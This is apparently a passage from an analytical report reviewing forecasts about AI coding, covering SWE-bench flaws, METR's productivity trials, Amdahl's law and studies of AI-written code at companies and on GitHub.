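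Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling. The forecasters had good reason to be optimistic, since AI companies work hard to raise their scores on this benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores at about 80 per cent, because earlier analyses had put the share of flawed problems at only 5 to 10 per cent. Between them, models had also solved 87 per cent of the problems.

A later audit makes flawed problems a more plausible explanation. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark, after experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution and rejected other working code.

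Models had solved some of those 82 problems. Without solving any of them, a model could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent, and a forecast of 88 per cent could not have come true. The 87 per cent that Epoch AI counted is about 435 problems, so it must include at least 17 of the faulty ones. A model might pass a faulty test by luck or because it saw the solution in training, and OpenAI has said that the benchmark was contaminated as well as badly designed.

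OpenAI then encouraged others to switch to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but a second audit estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. A forecaster who correctly predicted both AI's ability and the faults in the tests would have forecast a lower score than one who correctly predicted only the ability.

### The other half of the AI Digest survey

The participants underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it assigns to its own models.

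| Change in OpenAI's rating during 2025 | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The third rating was the biggest surprise. Many participants doubted that AI could discover a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that it could substantially help people with only basic training, and that ability was enough for the higher rating. These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not harm that has occurred, so revenue and public concern are better evidence of the conditions that accompanied the benchmark scores.

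About half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They forecast 2025 about as accurately as the others did, so their accuracy that year gave little reason to prefer either group's forecast for the next decade. Epoch AI quotes Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are a counterexample, since customers were paying for AI much sooner than even this optimistic group had predicted.

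### What a share of code counts

About seven months after Amodei's forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it had not come true even at his own company. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. He put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was lower, at over 80 per cent of merged code, meaning code that has become part of a shared project. Google has reported a share of 75 per cent.

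These percentages are hard to compare, because a company can count lines or whole changes, or rely on programmers' impressions, and can include or leave out code that it never used. Anthropic also seems very unrepresentative. In early 2026 Claude Code had written about 4 per cent of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, according to METR (2026), though that figure covers only one tool.

AI can also write a high share of the code without replacing the same share of a programmer's work. Suppose a programmer used to write 200 lines a day. Now she writes 100, and AI writes 900, including 500 lines of tests and documentation that she would once have skipped. AI writes 90 per cent of the code, but the amount she writes herself has fallen by only half.

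### Amdahl's law

Even if AI did exactly the coding that people used to do, the rest of a software project would limit the gain, as it does in AI research. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding is 30 per cent of a project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37.

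| Coding's share of the original time | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

When coding is 30 per cent of the work on a project, making it instant instead of ten times faster barely shortens the project. The remaining work can also grow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 30 of coding and 10 of code review by colleagues. AI cuts the coding to 3 hours, but the reviewers have more code to read and need 20. The project then takes 83 hours, which is only 1.2 times as fast.

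The law assumes that the project stays the same and that people do one thing at a time. A programmer can gain more than the formula allows by having several AI agents work at once, or by switching to projects that consist mostly of coding. AI can also speed up the rest of the work, as Amodei expected would happen with the islands.

### A slowdown that nobody predicted

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made programmers faster. The trial, run for METR, involved 16 developers who chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, which mainly meant Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

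| | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95 per cent interval for the measured effect was 2 to 39 per cent more time. The experts had detailed information about the trial and could earn money for accuracy. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. They still made it after using AI for many hours.

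With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share giving instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects well, so they needed less help, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on small, new projects or in unfamiliar code.

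When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though their work slowed down. This bears directly on the code shares that companies report. It is unclear how much of the extra code was useful.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

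METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Such choices can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 38 hours to about 19. If she leaves out the long one, the trial measures a saving of 5 per cent.

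METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that newer models probably make developers materially faster. The size of the speedup is unknown, and the most enthusiastic users are the most likely to be missing from the data.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally check before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

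| | Earlier level | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 (average for January–April 2025) | 44.3 |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | Near 0% | About 90% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

In the tenth month, the number of pull requests reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected the whole company. They estimate, in their main analysis, that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but developers chose when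 to adopt AI, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

Amdahl's law shows how AI could write such a high share of the code yet produce such a moderate gain. If AI made some tasks instant and left the rest unchanged, a gain of 1.46 times would mean those tasks had taken about 32 per cent of the developers' time, and a gain of 2.09 times would mean they had taken 52 per cent.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the company does not seem to have reached its target just by splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI sometimes writes more code than a task needs, and none of these checks measures what the extra code was worth to customers. Output rose by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that early-2025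 AI was little help in large, mature projects.

The target figure could not show how much code review changed. Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain, might not have appeared yet.

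Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output rose about 1.7-fold. AI revenue can therefore grow much faster than the work AI helps people produce. The spending might still be worthwhile. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds less than 6 per cent, so even a modest gain in useful work would cover it.

He and colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable to AI because it placed no limit on how much its developers could use the tools. They suggest treating its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

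### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much gains in coding led to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers who currently appear not to use AI might be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

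The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
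| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to check code and prepare releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, even lower than the values growth modellers use for the whole economy.

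Some of the drop from lines to commits may come from AI writing wordier code rather than from a human bottleneck, since nobody did 17 times as much useful work. The drop from pull requests to releases is better evidence of a bottleneck, but the release figure leaves out the majority of developers, who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted AI.

The 180 per cent is also an average of individual percentage changes, which gives a developer who makes one commit a month as much weight as a full-time professional. For agents that work alongside a programmer, the gain was 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and 62 per cent among the most active. When the quarters are weighted by how much they produced beforehand, total commits rose by roughly 70 per cent, compared with an average individual gain of about 110 per cent.

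Demirer and colleagues then looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, modestly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

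The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could lie. The results do count against the idea that cheap code would quickly give consumers much more software they want to use.

### Junior programmers

People who expect AI to write most code disagree about how it will affect young programmers. Some expect companies to stop hiring beginners, whose work is easiest to hand to a machine. Others expect AI to help beginners most, because it supplies knowledge they lack. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found the largest gains among less experienced workers in writing and customer support.

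At the company that set out to double its output, adopting AI raised output by 27 per cent for ordinary engineers, 42 per cent for senior ones and 39 per cent for those ranked above them, though the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Managers gained about 86 per cent, perhaps because some who had written little code began to contribute more. These results don't suggest that AI had made junior engineers there useless, but the study covers only employees and cannot show whom the company decided not to hire.

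Junior hiring could fall for several reasons besides AI. Technology companies hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they already have too many staff, and some move work abroad. The timing of a fall can partly test whether AI caused it. METR found that developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, although those developers were highly experienced. A drop in hiring before then would be hard to attribute to AI already being able to do beginners' work.

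Employers' expectations could still explain the fall in junior hiring. Economists, AI experts and the developers in METR's study all predicted large time savings that METR did not find. A manager who shared their optimism might have stopped hiring juniors years before AI could replace them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare younger and older workers within the same firms, and firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not.

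### Which expectations fared best

Amodei's date was too early for most programmers. Even at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests didn't reach about 90 per cent until spring 2026, roughly a year after his forecast and more than six months after its deadline. The share rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

His description of the surrounding conditions was more accurate. As long as people still made the design decisions and checked the code, AI raised their output without making them unnecessary. By April 2026 AI had begun to take over review, one of the islands he had in mind. That also fits his second stage, although a company may hand over review because its people are overwhelmed rather than because AI does it equally well.

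The experts in METR's trial may have been wrong mainly about timing. They forecast that AI would cut working time by 38 or 39 per cent, which means working about 1.6 times as fast. The main estimate by He and colleagues, 1.46, is not far below that, but it comes from a company where conditions were favourable, a year later, and it counts pull requests instead of hours. METR's slowdown would probably have been a worse guide to 2026 than the experts' forecast.

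It is harder to say how much of the later improvement came from better models. Demirer and colleagues found that among early users of Claude Code, the gain was steady for months and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. They could not separate the effect of new models from that of users' growing experience. When they treated August 2025, a month without a release, as a release month, their method found an effect as large as it did for the real releases.

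Kapoor and Narayanan were also fairly accurate in expecting AI's effects to lag behind its abilities, at least for finished software. But programmers adopted AI quickly. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, more than 70 per cent of developers said they used it every day in 2026. So the delay in this case came mostly after adoption, in learning to use the tools, review and finding users.

Some of that delay may be temporary. In He and colleagues' data, developers' output was 1.51 times its previous level after three months with AI and 1.99 times after nine. Demirer and colleagues followed each developer for only 30 weeks, or about seven months, so their figure for releases could still rise. If it stays near 30 per cent among people who have used agents for several years, a lasting bottleneck will be the better explanation.

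Outside programming, slow adoption may matter more. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used AI to simulate workers doing their jobs with a chatbot, and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 per cent of American occupations. People made little use of Claude for 79 per cent of the tasks with large predicted savings, though they may have used other AI systems. The simulated savings also may not occur in real workplaces. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as their inability to do physical work, the main obstacles Wan and colleagues identified were privacy rules and companies' closed computer systems.

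They also cite an estimate that mathematics and coding receive about 40 per cent of the effort put into AI benchmarks, although the related occupations make up only 3.5 per cent of American jobs. Programmers can test AI's work quickly and already keep most of what they need on a computer. A forecaster who expects other professions to follow the same course has to assume that AI can manage without those advantages, or that employers will reorganise the work to provide them.
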